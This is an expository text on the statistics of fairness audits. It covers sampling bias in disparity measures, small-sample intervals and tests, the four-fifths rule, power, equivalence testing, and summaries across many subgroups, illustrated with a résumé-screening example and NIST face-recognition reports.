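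Measures built from absolute values also lose the direction of the gap. ABCC, ABPC and the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance would be the same if the two groups swapped places. *KAISEN* (2026), a method for auditing clinical risk models, reports the absolute difference between two groups' AUCs. Dropping the absolute value restores the direction but lets opposite gaps cancel, which is why the narrow and wide groups get a *d* of 0. An auditor can avoid both problems by reporting the largest gap in each direction. For these groups, that is 9.7 points in the wide group's favour at a threshold of about 60 and 9.7 in the narrow group's favour at about 40.

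Distances are also biased upwards in small samples. Two random samples from the same population never have exactly the same distribution, and a distance can't be negative, so these chance differences don't average out to zero. With 50 people in each sample and no true difference, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance averages 16 points, more than the true distance of 9.7 between the narrow and wide groups. It would have to reach 28 points to be significant at the 0.05 level. For scores with a standard deviation of 15, ABCC averages about 0.037, compared with 0.024 for the real difference between men and women. With 1,000 people in each sample, these averages fall to about 4 points and 0.009. Estimates of *d* and the probability of outscoring can fall on either side of "no difference", so this bias affects them only if the auditor ignores the direction of the gap.

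The bias makes small groups look worse than large ones. *meval* (2025), a statistical toolbox for comparing subgroups, warns against expected calibration error for this reason. Expected calibration error is the average distance between a model's predicted probabilities and how often the outcome occurs, and it changes with sample size even if the model is equally well calibrated. Surana uses it to conclude that his original classifier is worse calibrated on every identity group than on other comments. The excess error is about 0.03 for the three largest groups, which have 474 to 566 comments each, and 0.134 for the smallest, which has 83. Group size probably explains some of that difference, and the confidence intervals do not remove the bias.

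A simple check is to shuffle the group labels many times and recalculate the distance after each shuffle. The results show how large a distance chance alone produces for groups of that size. Summaries over many groups have a related upward bias.

### Matching the statistic to the use

The right measure depends on how the employer uses the scores. If the employer has one fixed threshold, the auditor should compare selection rates at that threshold. An auditor who reports a different measure could miss a gap there or report one that affects nobody.

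If an employer ranks applicants and works down the list, a measure of ranking is more appropriate. One such measure is the probability that a random member of one group outscores a random member of the other, which is easy to explain and doesn't change when the scores are rescaled. Ho and Reardon convert it to standard deviation units with the formula *V* = √2 Φ⁻¹(*P*), where *P* is the probability and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function. For men and women, *V* and *d* are both 0.16, but only *V* would stay the same if the developer stretched part of the scale.

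Both versions describe the whole list, but employers usually read only the top. Most of the highest scorers come from the group with the wider spread of scores, even though a random member of that group has exactly a 50% chance of outscoring a random member of the other. The auditor should therefore count how many people from each group are in the part of the list that the employer reads.

If the threshold is unknown or changes, no single number is enough, and the auditor should plot the pass-rate gap against the threshold. Voice recognition researchers already do something similar. *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (2026) describes a fairness score that combines the largest gaps between groups in two kinds of error and is recalculated at each threshold. Some researchers then average that curve into one figure, but the average again includes irrelevant thresholds. The plot needs to cover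 only thresholds that someone might use. Vogel and colleagues apply the same idea to training by making the groups' distributions match only in the range where decisions will fall.

The curve also needs an uncertainty band. The usual 95% interval at each threshold is too narrow, because a reader who looks along the whole curve has many chances to find a gap that is only noise. A band that covers the entire true curve 95% of the time has to be wider, and with 1,000 men and 1,000 women it extends about 6.1 points on either side of the estimate. At a threshold of 60, the band runs from −0.1 to 12.1 points and so includes zero, while the interval for that threshold alone runs from 1.8 to 10.2. An auditor who knows the threshold in advance can therefore detect smaller gaps than one who has to allow for every threshold.

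## How far can a small subgroup's result be trusted?

With 1,000 men and 1,000 women, the résumé company can estimate the gap in pass rates to within about 4 percentage points. Most of its 40 cells have only about 50 people, and the cell of older women in category E has 8. Whether a result from such a small cell means anything depends on the likely size of the sampling error, which the company can calculate.

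### Four standard errors

As before, the standard error of a pass rate is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), and that of a gap between two separate groups is √(SE₁² + SE₂²), where SE₁ and SE₂ are the groups' own standard errors. Two other statistics need their own formulas:

- a mean score: *s*/√*n*, where *s* is the standard deviation of the scores
- the natural logarithm of a ratio of two pass rates: √((1 − *p*₁)/(*n*₁*p*₁) + (1 − *p*₂)/(*n*₂*p*₂))

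The impact ratio can't fall below 0 but has no upper limit, so its errors are lopsided. The auditor therefore calculates the interval on the logarithmic scale and converts the ends back. For women and men, the logarithm of the ratio, 0.85, is −0.16, with a standard error of 0.059. The 95% interval runs from −0.28 to −0.05, which corresponds to impact ratios from 0.76 to 0.95.

| Comparison | Applicants | Gap in pass rates (95% interval) | Impact ratio (95% interval) |
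|---|---|---|---|
| Women with men | 1,000 and 1,000 | 6 points (2 to 10) | 0.85 (0.76 to 0.95) |
| Category E with category A | 100 and 800 | 9 points (−1 to 19) | 0.775 (0.57 to 1.05) |
| Two cells, 17 and 20 passes | 50 and 50 | 6 points (−13 to 25) | 0.85 (0.51 to 1.42) |

The data in the last row are consistent with a tool that passes women half as often as men and with one that passes them 1.4 times as often. The mean scores of two such cells are no more informative. With a standard deviation of 15, the gap between the means has a standard error of 3 points, which is larger than the example's true gap of 2.4.

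In the formula for the ratio, *np* is the number of people who pass. If few people pass, the ratio is unstable even when the group is large.

### Two passes in ten, and no failures in fifty

These formulas work badly for very small counts. If 2 of 10 people pass, the ordinary 95% interval for the pass rate runs from −5% to 45%, even though a pass rate can't be negative. If nobody fails, the formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the result were certain.

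The Wilson interval avoids both problems. For each possible true rate, it uses the standard error that this rate would imply, and it keeps the rates that lie within 1.96 of those standard errors of the observed result. With *z* = 1.96, its two ends are

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For 2 passes in 10, this gives 6% to 51%.

The calculation is simpler when a subgroup has no failures. If the true failure rate is *r*, the chance of seeing no failures in 50 cases is (1 − *r*)⁵⁰, which drops to 5% when *r* is 5.8%. Fifty clean results are therefore compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 6%. For *n* clean results, this upper limit is roughly 3/*n*, so ruling out a failure rate above 1% takes about 300 clean results.

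Some software chooses its method by group size. The *meval* toolbox uses Wilson intervals for accuracy and other rates at every size. For the AUC, which measures ranking, it uses Newcombe's method up to 50 samples and DeLong's above that, because DeLong's intervals miss the true value too often in small groups. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) uses ordinary intervals for gaps in pass rates only if there are at least 30 passes and 30 failures both inside and outside the group. Otherwise it simulates the range of gaps consistent with the data, starting from a neutral assumption about the true rates. The approximations get worse gradually as groups shrink, so the cutoffs of 50 and 30 are conventions.

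No test of a group's own data can detect a disadvantage if the group is so small that even the rejection of every member would not be significant. Ferrara and colleagues map this "no-power" zone. If a model rejects 90% of all people, their test cannot find that it disadvantages a group of fewer than 35, even if it rejects every member. The résumé tool rejects 63% of applicants, so the chance that it would reject eight typical applicants in a row is 2.5%, which is about the limit for significance in a two-sided test. If the tool rejected all eight older women in category E, the result would only just be significant, and in a cell of seven even the rejection of everyone would not be. For a cell that small, the company would have to wait for more applicants or use partial pooling, which combines a cell's data with those of other groups.

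### False alarms from the four-fifths rule

The four-fifths rule takes no account of any of this. Suppose that a tool treats two groups identically and that each has a true pass rate of 30%. The chance that one group's observed rate is still less than four-fifths of the other's is:

| People in each group | Chance of a false alarm |
|---|---|
| 10 | 76% |
| 50 | 46% |
| 100 | 30% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% |

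With 10 people in each group, the rule raises an alarm unless the numbers of passes are equal or form one of a few close pairs, such as 4 and 5. False alarms can also be common in large groups if the tool passes few people. With 1,000 people in each group and a true pass rate of 5%, only about 50 in each group pass, and the false-alarm rate is about 25%. False alarms are even more common with more than two groups, because the rule compares the lowest rate with the highest.

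The rule also misses real disparities. If the true rates are 30% and 21%, a ratio of 0.7, and each group has 50 people, then more than a third of the time the lower group's observed ratio is 0.8 or higher.

Statisticians pointed out both errors soon after the federal agencies adopted the rule. In *An Analysis of the EEOCC “Four-Fifths” Rule* (1979), Greenberg calculated how often they would occur for a range of true pass rates, and concluded that the rule would often miss real discrimination and often flag procedures that treated everyone alike. Boardman's *Another Analysis of the EEOCC “Four-Fifths” Rule* (also 1979) assumes that the employer has a fixed number of places, so hiring from one group leaves fewer places for the other. If 6 of 20 applicants get a job and each group has 10 applicants, the false-alarm rate is then 63%, compared with 76% when the number of places isn't fixed.

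Roth, Bobko and Switzer (2006), in *Modeling the behavior of the 4/5ths rule for determining adverse impact*, simulated hiring from two groups with no true difference between them. With 200 applicants, 12% of them from the minority group, and selection rates of 10% or 30%, the 4/5ths rule gave a false alarm 10% to 35% of the time. Adding a significance test removed many of these false alarms. The paper also describes the "N of 1" rule, which recalculates the ratio as if the employer had selected one more person from the group with the lower selection rate and one fewer from the other. For categories E and A, this raises the ratio from 0.775 to just over the 0.80 threshold.

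Some researchers now require both a low ratio and a significant result. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026), a position shows adverse impact only if the ratio is below 0.8 and a test of the difference gives a *z* of at least 1.96, the usual 0.05 level. The paper also argues that auditors should analyse each position separately when one vendor's algorithm serves many employers. This keeps one employer's results from hiding another's, but it also makes the samples smaller, so significance is harder to reach. If 20 of 50 men pass, a position meets both conditions only if 10 or fewer of the 50 women pass, which is a ratio of 0.5 or less.

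Raghavan and Kim's example of two firms shows the same difficulty. Both firms select 30% of men and 20% of women, but one has 100 applicants of each sex and the other has 10. Raghavan and Kim rightly call the disparity at the larger firm clearly more meaningful, but its p-value is about 0.10, so the larger firm would not meet the double condition either. The smaller firm's p-value is about 0.6.

### How many people a test needs

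To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap between true pass rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ at the 0.05 level, an auditor needs about this many people in each group:

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the 80% power. For rates of 40% and 34%, *n* is about 1,010. Because the formula squares the gap, detecting a gap half as large takes about four times as many people. With 50 people per cell, only very large gaps can be detected. If men pass at 40%, women would have to pass at about 16% for the gap to be detected.

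Raghavan and Kim point out that a given difference is easier to detect when the rates are close to 0% or 100%, because such rates vary less from sample to sample. By the formula above, distinguishing 0.1% from 5.1% takes about a tenth as many people as distinguishing 50% from 55%.

Collins and Morris (2008), in *Testing for adverse impact when sample size is small*, compared several tests on small samples and found that significance testing was of limited value because its power was so low. A small sample can also point in the wrong direction. If the true rates are 40% for men and 34% for women, a comparison of 50 men and 50 women will show a higher rate for women about 23% of the time. *Access Denied* (2025), which studies what data auditors need, reports similar reversals when the true disparity is small. It also found that when the audit sample shrank by 70%, the share of estimates inside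 the full audit's confidence interval fell from 100% to 68% on average.

### How much data a threshold throws away

An auditor who has the scores can get more out of a small group by comparing means. If one group's scores follow the same bell curve as another's but sit slightly lower, by a fraction *δ* of a standard deviation, the mean falls by *δ* and its standard error is 1/√*n*. The pass rate falls by *φ*(*c*)*δ*, where *φ*(*c*) is the height of the standard bell curve at the threshold, and its standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). The pass rate therefore keeps this fraction of the information that the mean has about the shift:

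*φ*(*c*)² / (*p*(1 − *p*))

| Share who pass | Information kept | People needed, relative to comparing means |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 64% | 1.6 times |
| 40% | 62% | 1.6 times |
| 10% | 34% | 2.9 times |
| 5% | 22% | 4.5 times |

In the résumé example, the company would need about 610 people of each sex to detect the gap in mean scores with 80% power, compared with about 1,010 for the gap in pass rates. But comparing means doesn't give a very small subgroup enough power. With 50 people of each sex, it raises the power only from about 10% to 13%. The gain also depends on the whole distribution shifting. If the tool treats women differently only near the threshold, the means may hardly differ.

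In small cells the mean can also be the worse choice. Suppose seven of the eight older women in category E score 55, 58, 60, 61, 62, 63 and 64, and the tool can't read the eighth résumé and gives it 0. That lowers the mean from 60.4 to 52.9 but the median only from 61 to 60.5. The pass rate falls from 5 in 7 to 5 in 8.

Scores that pile up at one end of a scale cause a different problem. If 98% of a chatbot's answers have a harm score of 0 and the other 2% score 90, the true mean is 1.8. But more than a third of samples of 50 answers will contain no harmful answers, so their measured mean and standard error will both be 0. The same problem can occur with coarse scales. If ten answers all receive 5 out of 5, there is no spread from which to estimate an error.

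The mean's advantage in the table also depends on the data following a bell curve. For the Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and more extreme values, a cut at the median keeps twice as much information about a shift as the mean does.

### Fisher's exact test and its alternatives

When counts are small, many auditors use Fisher's exact test. It takes the size of each group and the total number of passes as given, and calculates how often chance alone would divide the passes at least as unevenly as in the data. It needs no large-sample approximation, but it is too cautious. If 6 of 20 applicants pass and each group has 10 members, the passes can split 3–3, 4–2, 5–1 or 6–0 in either direction. Only 6–0 gives a p-value below 0.05, and it happens 1.1% of the time if the groups are alike. The false alarm rate is therefore 1.1% instead of the intended 5%, so the test misses more real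 gaps. According to *Elucidating the Foundations of Statistical Inference with 2 x 2 Tables*, having so few possible splits affects tests that fix the totals much more than tests that don't.

The mid-p version of Fisher's test adds half the probability of the observed result to the full probability of anything more extreme. Lydersen (2018), in *Analysis of 2x2 contingency tables*, uses data from a trial of adrenaline for children in cardiac arrest. After 24 hours, 1 of 34 children on a high dose was alive, compared with 7 of 34 on the standard dose. Fisher's test gives a p-value of 0.054, its mid-p version gives 0.030, and an exact test that doesn't fix the total number of survivors gives 0.028. The p-value is therefore above or below 0.05 depending on the test, which is a good reason to choose the test before looking at the data.

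The mid-p version of Fisher's exact test is a sensible default for small cells. In simulations reported in *Using Lancaster's Mid-P Correction to the Fisher's Exact Test for Adverse Impact*, Biddle and Morris (2011) found that it outperformed Fisher's test across a wide range of conditions typical of hiring data. It also controlled false alarms better than the ordinary *z*-test in very small samples, though the *z*-test sometimes had slightly more power. The mid-p version can exceed its nominal false-alarm rate, but Lydersen describes the violations as seldom large.

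Name-swap audits need a different test, such as McNemar's, because the same résumé appears under both names. McNemar's test uses only the pairs that got different answers. If there are eight such pairs and seven favour the white name, the exact version gives a p-value of 0.070 and the mid-p version 0.039. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) recommends the mid-p version over the exact one.

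A p-value doesn't show how large the gap might be, so the auditor should report an interval as well. Newcombe's interval for the difference between two rates combines the two groups' Wilson intervals. For the smaller of Raghavan and Kim's two firms, it runs from 26 percentage points in women's favour to 44 in men's. For the larger, it runs from 2 points in women's favour to 22 in men's.

### Showing that a gap is small

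Neither of those firms has a significant gap, but that doesn't show that they treat men and women alike. A non-significant result can mean that the gap is small or that the sample is too small to detect it. Some auditing methods nevertheless treat it as a pass. In *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026), a model earns a fairness certificate if the confidence intervals for its disparities contain zero. Under that rule, a tool with a real disparity is more likely to be certified if its developer collects less data. For example, a tool with true pass rates of 40% and 34% for the two sexes would get its certificate about nine times in ten if the auditor tested 50 people of each sex, and about one time in five with 1,000 of each.

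Equivalence testing puts the burden of proof on the claim that the gap is acceptably small. The auditor chooses a margin, the largest acceptable gap, and tries to reject the hypothesis that the true gap is larger. This takes two tests, one against a gap beyond the margin in the men's favour and one against a gap beyond it in the women's favour. If both tests reject at the 0.05 level, the data support the claim that the gap is no larger than the margin. Equivalently, the auditor can check whether the whole 90% confidence interval for the gap lies within the margin in both directions.

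For the 1,000 men and 1,000 women, the 90% interval runs from 2.5 to 9.5 points, so the company can claim that the gap is no larger than 10 points, but not 5. The gap is also significantly different from zero, so a significance test and an equivalence test with a 10-point margin can both reject their null hypotheses on the same data. With two cells of 50 and the same pass rates, the company could rule out only gaps larger than about 22 points. To have an 80% chance of showing that the gap is no larger than 5 points, it would need about 1,640 people in each group, even if the true gap were zero.

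The same logic can support a finding against the tool. In *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing*, Tang, Xie and Zhu (2026) declare a violation only if the lower bound for the gap is above the tolerance. With a tolerance of 2 points, the résumé tool's lower bound of 2.5 would show a violation. With a tolerance of 5, the auditor should report that the data show neither a violation nor compliance. Cherian and Candès similarly test subgroups against a tolerance of 0.05 in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (2023). For early screening, Tang and colleagues also offer a more sensitive version, which misses fewer violations but accepts more false alarms near the tolerance. Neither version lets a developer infer that an unflagged group is safe, because both assume the gap is acceptable unless the data show otherwise.

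When a result's confidence interval contains the pass mark, the verdict can also depend on the settings the model runs with. In *Same Model, Different People*, Zhang and Chu (2026) repeated fairness audits with the same models running at lower numerical precision, which changes the scores slightly. For one group of models, this changed 6 of the 17 pass-or-fail verdicts whose confidence interval contained the pass mark, and none of the other 43.

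The hard part is choosing the margin, because statistical methods can't determine whether a gap of 5 points is acceptable. A developer who picks the margin after seeing the interval can always choose one wide enough to pass, so the auditor should set it in advance and justify it.

### Repeated answers about the same résumé

All these formulas take *n* to be the number of independent cases. Language models can give different answers to the same prompt, so evaluators often run each item many times, as Roy and colleagues did when they scored each résumé 20 times. Running 50 résumés 20 times produces 1,000 outputs but still only 50 résumés. If *m* is the number of runs per item and *ρ* is the correlation between two runs on the same item, the outputs are worth about as much as this many independent cases:

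total outputs / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

With a correlation of 0.9, the 1,000 outputs provide as much information as about 55 independent cases. At a pass rate of 40%, the true standard error is 6.6 percentage points, but treating the outputs as independent would give 1.5. With a correlation of 0.3, the outputs would provide as much information as about 150 independent cases.

Human data can also contain repeated observations. Each of Zhang and Chu's hospital records covers one stay, and a patient may have several, so a small group can look larger than it is. They check their results with tests that treat the patient as the unit of analysis. For repeated model outputs, the simplest remedy is to average the runs for each item and then apply the formulas with *n* equal to the number of items.

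Repeats are still useful for measuring how much a model's output varies from one call to the next. *AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) used them this way in a test of 7,909 decisions on hiring, lending and medical triage. The group effects that remained after its checks, all in hiring, were 0.16 to 0.31 of the standard deviation between calls. An auditor who ran each version of a résumé only once could easily mistake variation between calls for an effect of the name.

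## Why does the gap between best and worst group grow as groups are added?

Suppose the résumé tool has a true pass rate of 30% in each of 40 cells, and each cell has 50 members. Each cell's measured rate then has a standard error of 6.5 percentage points, and the best and worst cells differ only by chance. On average, the best cell's measured rate is about 44% and the worst cell's is about 16%. The gap is about 28 points and the ratio of worst to best is 0.37, far below four-fifths, although the tool has no disparity.

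The next table splits the same 2,000 applicants into different numbers of equal groups, all with a true pass rate of 30%:

| Groups | People in each | Average gap between best and worst | Typical ratio of worst to best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,000 | 1.6 points | 0.95 |
| 5 | 400 | 5.3 points | 0.84 |
| 10 | 200 | 10 points | 0.72 |
| 20 | 100 | 17 points | 0.56 |
| 40 | 50 | 28 points | 0.37 |

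The gap grows partly because having more groups makes an extreme result more likely by chance, and partly because each group has fewer people. With 40 groups of 1,000 people, the average gap would be only 6.3 points, and with two groups of 50 it would be 7.3.

Cells in real evaluations differ in size, and the smallest usually have the highest and lowest observed pass rates. A cell of eight people with a true pass rate of 30% has no passes about 6% of the time. If ten of the 40 cells were like this, there would be a 45% chance that at least one had an observed pass rate of zero, which would make the ratio of worst to best zero.

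### Six summaries with the same bias

Lum and colleagues examined six cross-group summaries, including the gap between best and worst. Three depend on an extreme group, and the other three, including the variance, measure spread. When they reviewed fairness toolkits in 2022, Microsoft's Fairlearn used the best and worst groups, and LinkedIn's LiFT used inequality measures such as the entropy index. Neither reported a margin of error for these figures.

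Sampling error inflates all six summaries, just as it inflates the distance between two groups' score distributions. Suppose a group's true rate is 2 points above the average, and sampling error is equally likely to raise or lower its measured rate by 3 points. The group then measures either 5 points above the average or 1 point below it, so its measured distance from the average has a mean of 3 points instead of 2. Lum and colleagues prove this for two of the summaries with Jensen's inequality, a general result about functions that curve upwards. The reported rate for the best group is also too high on average, for a similar reason. The measured rate of the group that is truly best is right on average, but whenever sampling error lifts another group above it, the evaluator reports the higher rate.

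For the variance, they derive the exact size of the bias. If σ₁ to σ_K are the standard errors of the *K* groups' rates, then

expected measured variance = true variance + (σ₁² + … + σ_K²)/*K*

Sampling error raises the expected square of each group's rate by σ², the group's squared standard error, so it raises the expected sum of squares by the sum of the σ². The variance formula subtracts *K* times the square of the average rate, and sampling error raises the expected value of that term by 1/*K* of the same sum. The difference is (1 − 1/*K*) times the sum, and dividing by *K* − 1 gives the average squared standard error. In the 40 identical cells, the true variance is 0, but the expected measured variance is 42 squared points, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 6.5 points.

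Lum and colleagues tested all six summaries by simulation. They split 5,000 people evenly into 5 to 150 groups, spaced the groups' true rates evenly between a lower limit and 90%, and repeated each set-up 1,000 times. Every summary overstated the true disparity, and did so by more as the number of groups grew. They note that this growth depends on the even split, so the bias could be larger for a characteristic with a few groups of very unequal size than for one with many groups of equal size.

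The bias matters most when an evaluator compares characteristics such as age and language. One illustration has 15 age groups and 40 languages. If a spam filter were right 90% of the time for everyone, and 5,000 test messages were spread evenly across the groups, the gap between best and worst would average about 6 points by age and 12 by language. A developer might then spend months trying to close the language gap, and possibly make the filter less accurate for everyone.

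### Subtracting the noise

The bias in the variance equals the average squared standard error, so an evaluator can estimate and subtract it. The statistician William Cochran used this correction in 1954, and it later became common in meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies. Lum and colleagues brought it to fairness evaluation.

For the five ethnic categories in the résumé example, the measured variance is 15 squared points and the average squared standard error is 8.8. Subtracting the second from the first gives a corrected variance of 6.2, so the estimated standard deviation of the true rates is 2.5 points instead of 3.9. Category E, with only 100 applicants, accounts for almost half of the 8.8.

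The subtraction sometimes gives a negative number, which Lum and colleagues replace with zero. This makes the estimate slightly too high on average when the true variance is close to zero. The usual formula for the squared standard error, *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*, also gives zero whenever everyone or no one in a cell passes, which is always true in a cell of one person, so the correction subtracts nothing for the noisiest cells. Dividing by *n* − 1 instead of *n* makes the squared standard error correct on average for cells of at least two people, but no formula can estimate the error of a cell of one from its own data.

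### Why the bootstrap brings the bias back

The corrected variance also needs a confidence interval, which evaluators commonly get with the bootstrap. They resample each group's members with replacement, keeping the group's size the same, and recalculate the corrected variance. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval.

The bootstrap treats the measured rates as if they were the true ones and adds a second round of sampling error to them. Each resampled rate therefore contains two layers of noise, and together they have a variance of

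2*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* − *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*²

For the 40 identical cells, the variance between cells in a bootstrap sample is about 83 squared points, roughly twice the original 42, because resampling adds a second layer of sampling noise. Subtracting only one layer leaves about 40 squared points of disparity that doesn't exist. The "double-corrected" estimator of Lum and colleagues subtracts both layers from every bootstrap sample.

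They tested it on 5,000 simulated people in 100 groups. The groups had either 50 members each or between 10 and 90, and the true rates were either 80% for every group or spread evenly from 10% to 90%. The table shows how often a 95% interval contained the true variance:

| Group sizes | True rates | No correction | One correction | Double correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | Equal | 0% | 0% | 99.7% |
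| Unequal | Equal | 0% | 0% | 99.3% |
| Equal | Unequal | 15.4% | 67.6% | 94.9% |
| Unequal | Unequal | 10.4% | 60.4% | 93.0% |

When the groups were truly equal, none of the 1,000 uncorrected intervals contained the true value. The double correction is a clear improvement, but it was tested only on equal groups and very unequal ones. In the unequal scenario, the true rates have a standard deviation of about 23 points, nearly ten times the estimate for the résumé example's ethnic categories. The simulations don't show how often the method would detect a moderate disparity, and Lum and colleagues call for comparisons with older estimators from meta-analysis.

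### A disparity that disappears

They also applied the method to the Adult income data, which contain 48,842 records from the 1994 US census. They trained a model on 70% of the records to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year, and it was right 87.3% of the time on the rest. They then compared its results across 8 age groups, 5 racial groups and the 40 combinations of age and race. White people made up 86% of the test data, the smallest racial group 0.9%, and the oldest age group 0.1%, or about 15 people.

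The largest change was in the true positive rate, the share of actual high earners that the model identifies. Without the correction, the intervals for its variance excluded zero, so an evaluator would have reported a clear disparity by both race and age. With the double correction, they included zero. The true positive rate is especially vulnerable because it is calculated only from actual high earners. *KAISEN* makes the same point about medical audits, where the number that matters is how many patients in the smaller group have the disease.

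The corrected result shows only that this test set is too small to tell whether the model serves all groups equally well. *Artificial Intelligence/Operations Research Workshop 2 Report Out* (Dickerson, Dilkina and colleagues, 2023) summarises a talk in which Lum warned that a small measured disparity does not guarantee fairness.

### How face-recognition testers chose a summary

Face recognition testers have the same problem with many groups and settled on different summaries. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) measures false matches between photographs of different people. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* compares 50 groups, defined by five regions of birth, five age bands and two sexes, at a threshold that gives about 3 false matches per 100,000 comparisons overall.

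In July 2022 NIST published a draft report on how to summarize such results, as Part 8 of its series of vendor tests. According to Biometric Update's *NIST seeks feedback on measurement of biometric bias*, the draft built on criteria for a good summary from Howard, Laird and colleagues (2022), who tested earlier proposals in *Evaluating Proposed Fairness Models for Face Recognition Algorithms*. NIST concluded that no candidate perfectly suited its results. One difficulty was that an algorithm with almost no errors for one group and few for another can look worse than one that makes many errors for both.

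Two invented algorithms show the difficulty. Algorithm X makes fewer errors than algorithm Y in each of four groups:

| | Algorithm X | Algorithm Y |
|---|---|---|
| False matches per 100,000 comparisons | 0.1, 2, 2, 4 | 20, 30, 30, 40 |
| Worst minus best | 3.9 | 20 |
| Worst ÷ best | 40 | 2 |
| Worst ÷ arithmetic mean | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| Worst ÷ geometric mean | 3.6 | 1.4 |
| Average distance from geometric mean, in powers of ten | 0.53 | 0.08 |
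| Gini coefficient | 0.36 | 0.13 |

The last five rows are the summaries that NIST now publishes for each algorithm, and all five make X look less fair. The geometric mean is the *K*th root of the product of *K* rates. The Gini coefficient is the average absolute difference in rates between all pairs of groups, divided by twice the mean rate. NIST's description leaves out the "twice", so anyone comparing published Gini values should check which formula was used.

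Biometric Update reports that NIST's leading candidate was the worst rate divided by the geometric mean. This measure changes less than worst-to-best when one group has very few errors. If X's best group had 0.01 false matches instead of 0.1, worst-to-best would rise from 40 to 400, but the ratio to the geometric mean would rise only from 3.6 to 6.3. The ratio to the arithmetic mean would hardly change, but it can never exceed the number of groups, because the worst group is part of the mean. The ratio to the geometric mean is undefined if any group has no errors, because the geometric mean is then zero.

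NIST's first results with this measure ranged from just over 6 to more than 300 for false matches, and mostly from 1 to 2 for failures to match two photographs of the same person. The company Corsight announced that its algorithm had equal false match rates for men and women across the Black and white test groups, but the algorithm's worst false match rate over all the groups was 20.63 times the geometric mean.

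Biometric Update's *Bias and morphing remain challenges in face biometrics, but measures are improving* (2022) reported that the draft was still not final that November. An international standard, ISO/IEC's *Quantifying biometric system performance variation across demographic groups* (2024), followed in October 2024. For more than two groups, it gives two summaries: the ratio of the largest error rate to the geometric mean, and the Gini coefficient. It leaves the acceptable level of disparity to regulators and buyers, but requires testers to state in advance the sample size they need and the rates of false alarms and misses they will accept. ISO/IEC already lists the standard as due for revision.

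Researchers have started to use the Gini coefficient. *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2026) adopts it and strongly discourages the older practice of reporting the standard deviation of accuracy across groups. But the Gini coefficient can make an inaccurate system look fairer than an accurate one. In *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs*, Öztürk, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2026) tested nine models that take both images and text on matching faces. FaceLLM-8B, the only one specialised for faces and the most accurate, had an error rate of about 5% and a Gini coefficient of 0.092 across ethnic groups. Qwen2-VL-2B had an error rate of about 34%, not far from guessing, but a lower coefficient of 0.059, which counts as fairer.

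None of these summaries subtracts sampling error. For the 40 identical résumé cells, the Gini coefficient of the pass rates would average about 0.12, and the highest rate would be about 1.5 times the geometric mean. With perfect measurement, the Gini coefficient would be 0 and the ratio would be 1.

### What a measure of spread hides

Lum and colleagues focus on the variance for convenience, because its bias has an exact formula. But the variance is in squared percentage points, which mean little to most readers. Taking the square root converts it back to percentage points, but the result still treats a group that does unusually well the same as one that does unusually badly.

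The variance can also hide a group with a very low pass rate. Suppose 39 cells pass at 30% and one passes at 10%. The standard deviation is about 3 points, the same as if half the cells passed at 33.1% and the other half at 26.9%. Few people would regard these as equally serious, because in the first case one group's pass rate is a third of everyone else's.

The main argument for reporting the worst group is that it accounts for every subgroup. *Characterizing Intersectional Group Fairness with Worst-Case Comparisons* (2021) proposes the ratio of the lowest to the highest result over all intersectional subgroups, so that no combination of attributes is overlooked. *Bias Detection via Maximum Subgroup Discrepancy* (2025) favors a worst-case measure because a small maximum discrepancy guarantees that every subgroup's discrepancy is small. A low value on a measure of spread doesn't guarantee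 this.

The argument is right that people want to know about the worst group, but it applies to the group that is truly worst, and an evaluator only sees which group measured worst. Evaluators should therefore report the measured worst group's result alongside what chance alone could have produced. They should give that group's own rate as well as its gap from the best group, because the gap alone would make the Qwen model look good despite its very poor performance.

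### Setting the worst group against chance

For the 40 identical cells, the gap between best and worst exceeds about 36 points only one time in twenty, so a measured gap of 30 points is unremarkable. When cells differ in size, shuffling the group labels, as described earlier, gives the equivalent limit.

*Statistical Methods for Testing Equity of False Non Match Rates* (Schuckers, Fatima and colleagues, 2023) uses the bootstrap to calculate how far the most extreme category is likely to stray by chance, and flags only categories outside that margin. In its simulations, 400 people each made ten attempts at a face match, with a true failure rate of 2.5%. The margin at the 95th percentile was 1.8 percentage points with three categories and 3.0 with six. For ratios, the margin rose from 2.7 to 290, because ratios become unstable when a category contains few errors. With 1,200 people, the ratio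 margin rose only from 1.6 to 2.5.

They then applied the method to police photographs of 13,160 people. The overall failure rate was 2.96%, and chance could explain group rates between 2.02% and 3.90%. The rates for White people (5.30%) and women (5.66%) fell outside that range, so chance alone did not explain the worst group's result. *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification* (2024) similarly calls a product inequitable for a group only if the group's failure rate falls outside bounds calculated by assuming that all groups are equal.

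*KAISEN* compares each gap with the smallest gap detectable with the available data. On synthetic patient data covering 16 diseases and 15 ways of dividing patients, the size of the raw gap correlated only moderately with how often it was significant (rank correlation 0.56). Dividing each gap by its detectable minimum raised the correlation to 0.78. When a large gap barely exceeds its minimum, evaluators need more data before changing the model.

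### Confirming the worst group on fresh data

A margin for chance shows whether the worst group stands out, but that group's measured rate is still too extreme because the evaluator chose it for being extreme. To correct this, the evaluator can use the original results only to pick the worst group, then measure that group again on new people. If all 40 groups have the same true pass rate of 30%, the group that first scored 16% will average 30% the second time. This second test also involves one comparison instead of 40, which avoids most of the difficulties of testing many groups at once.

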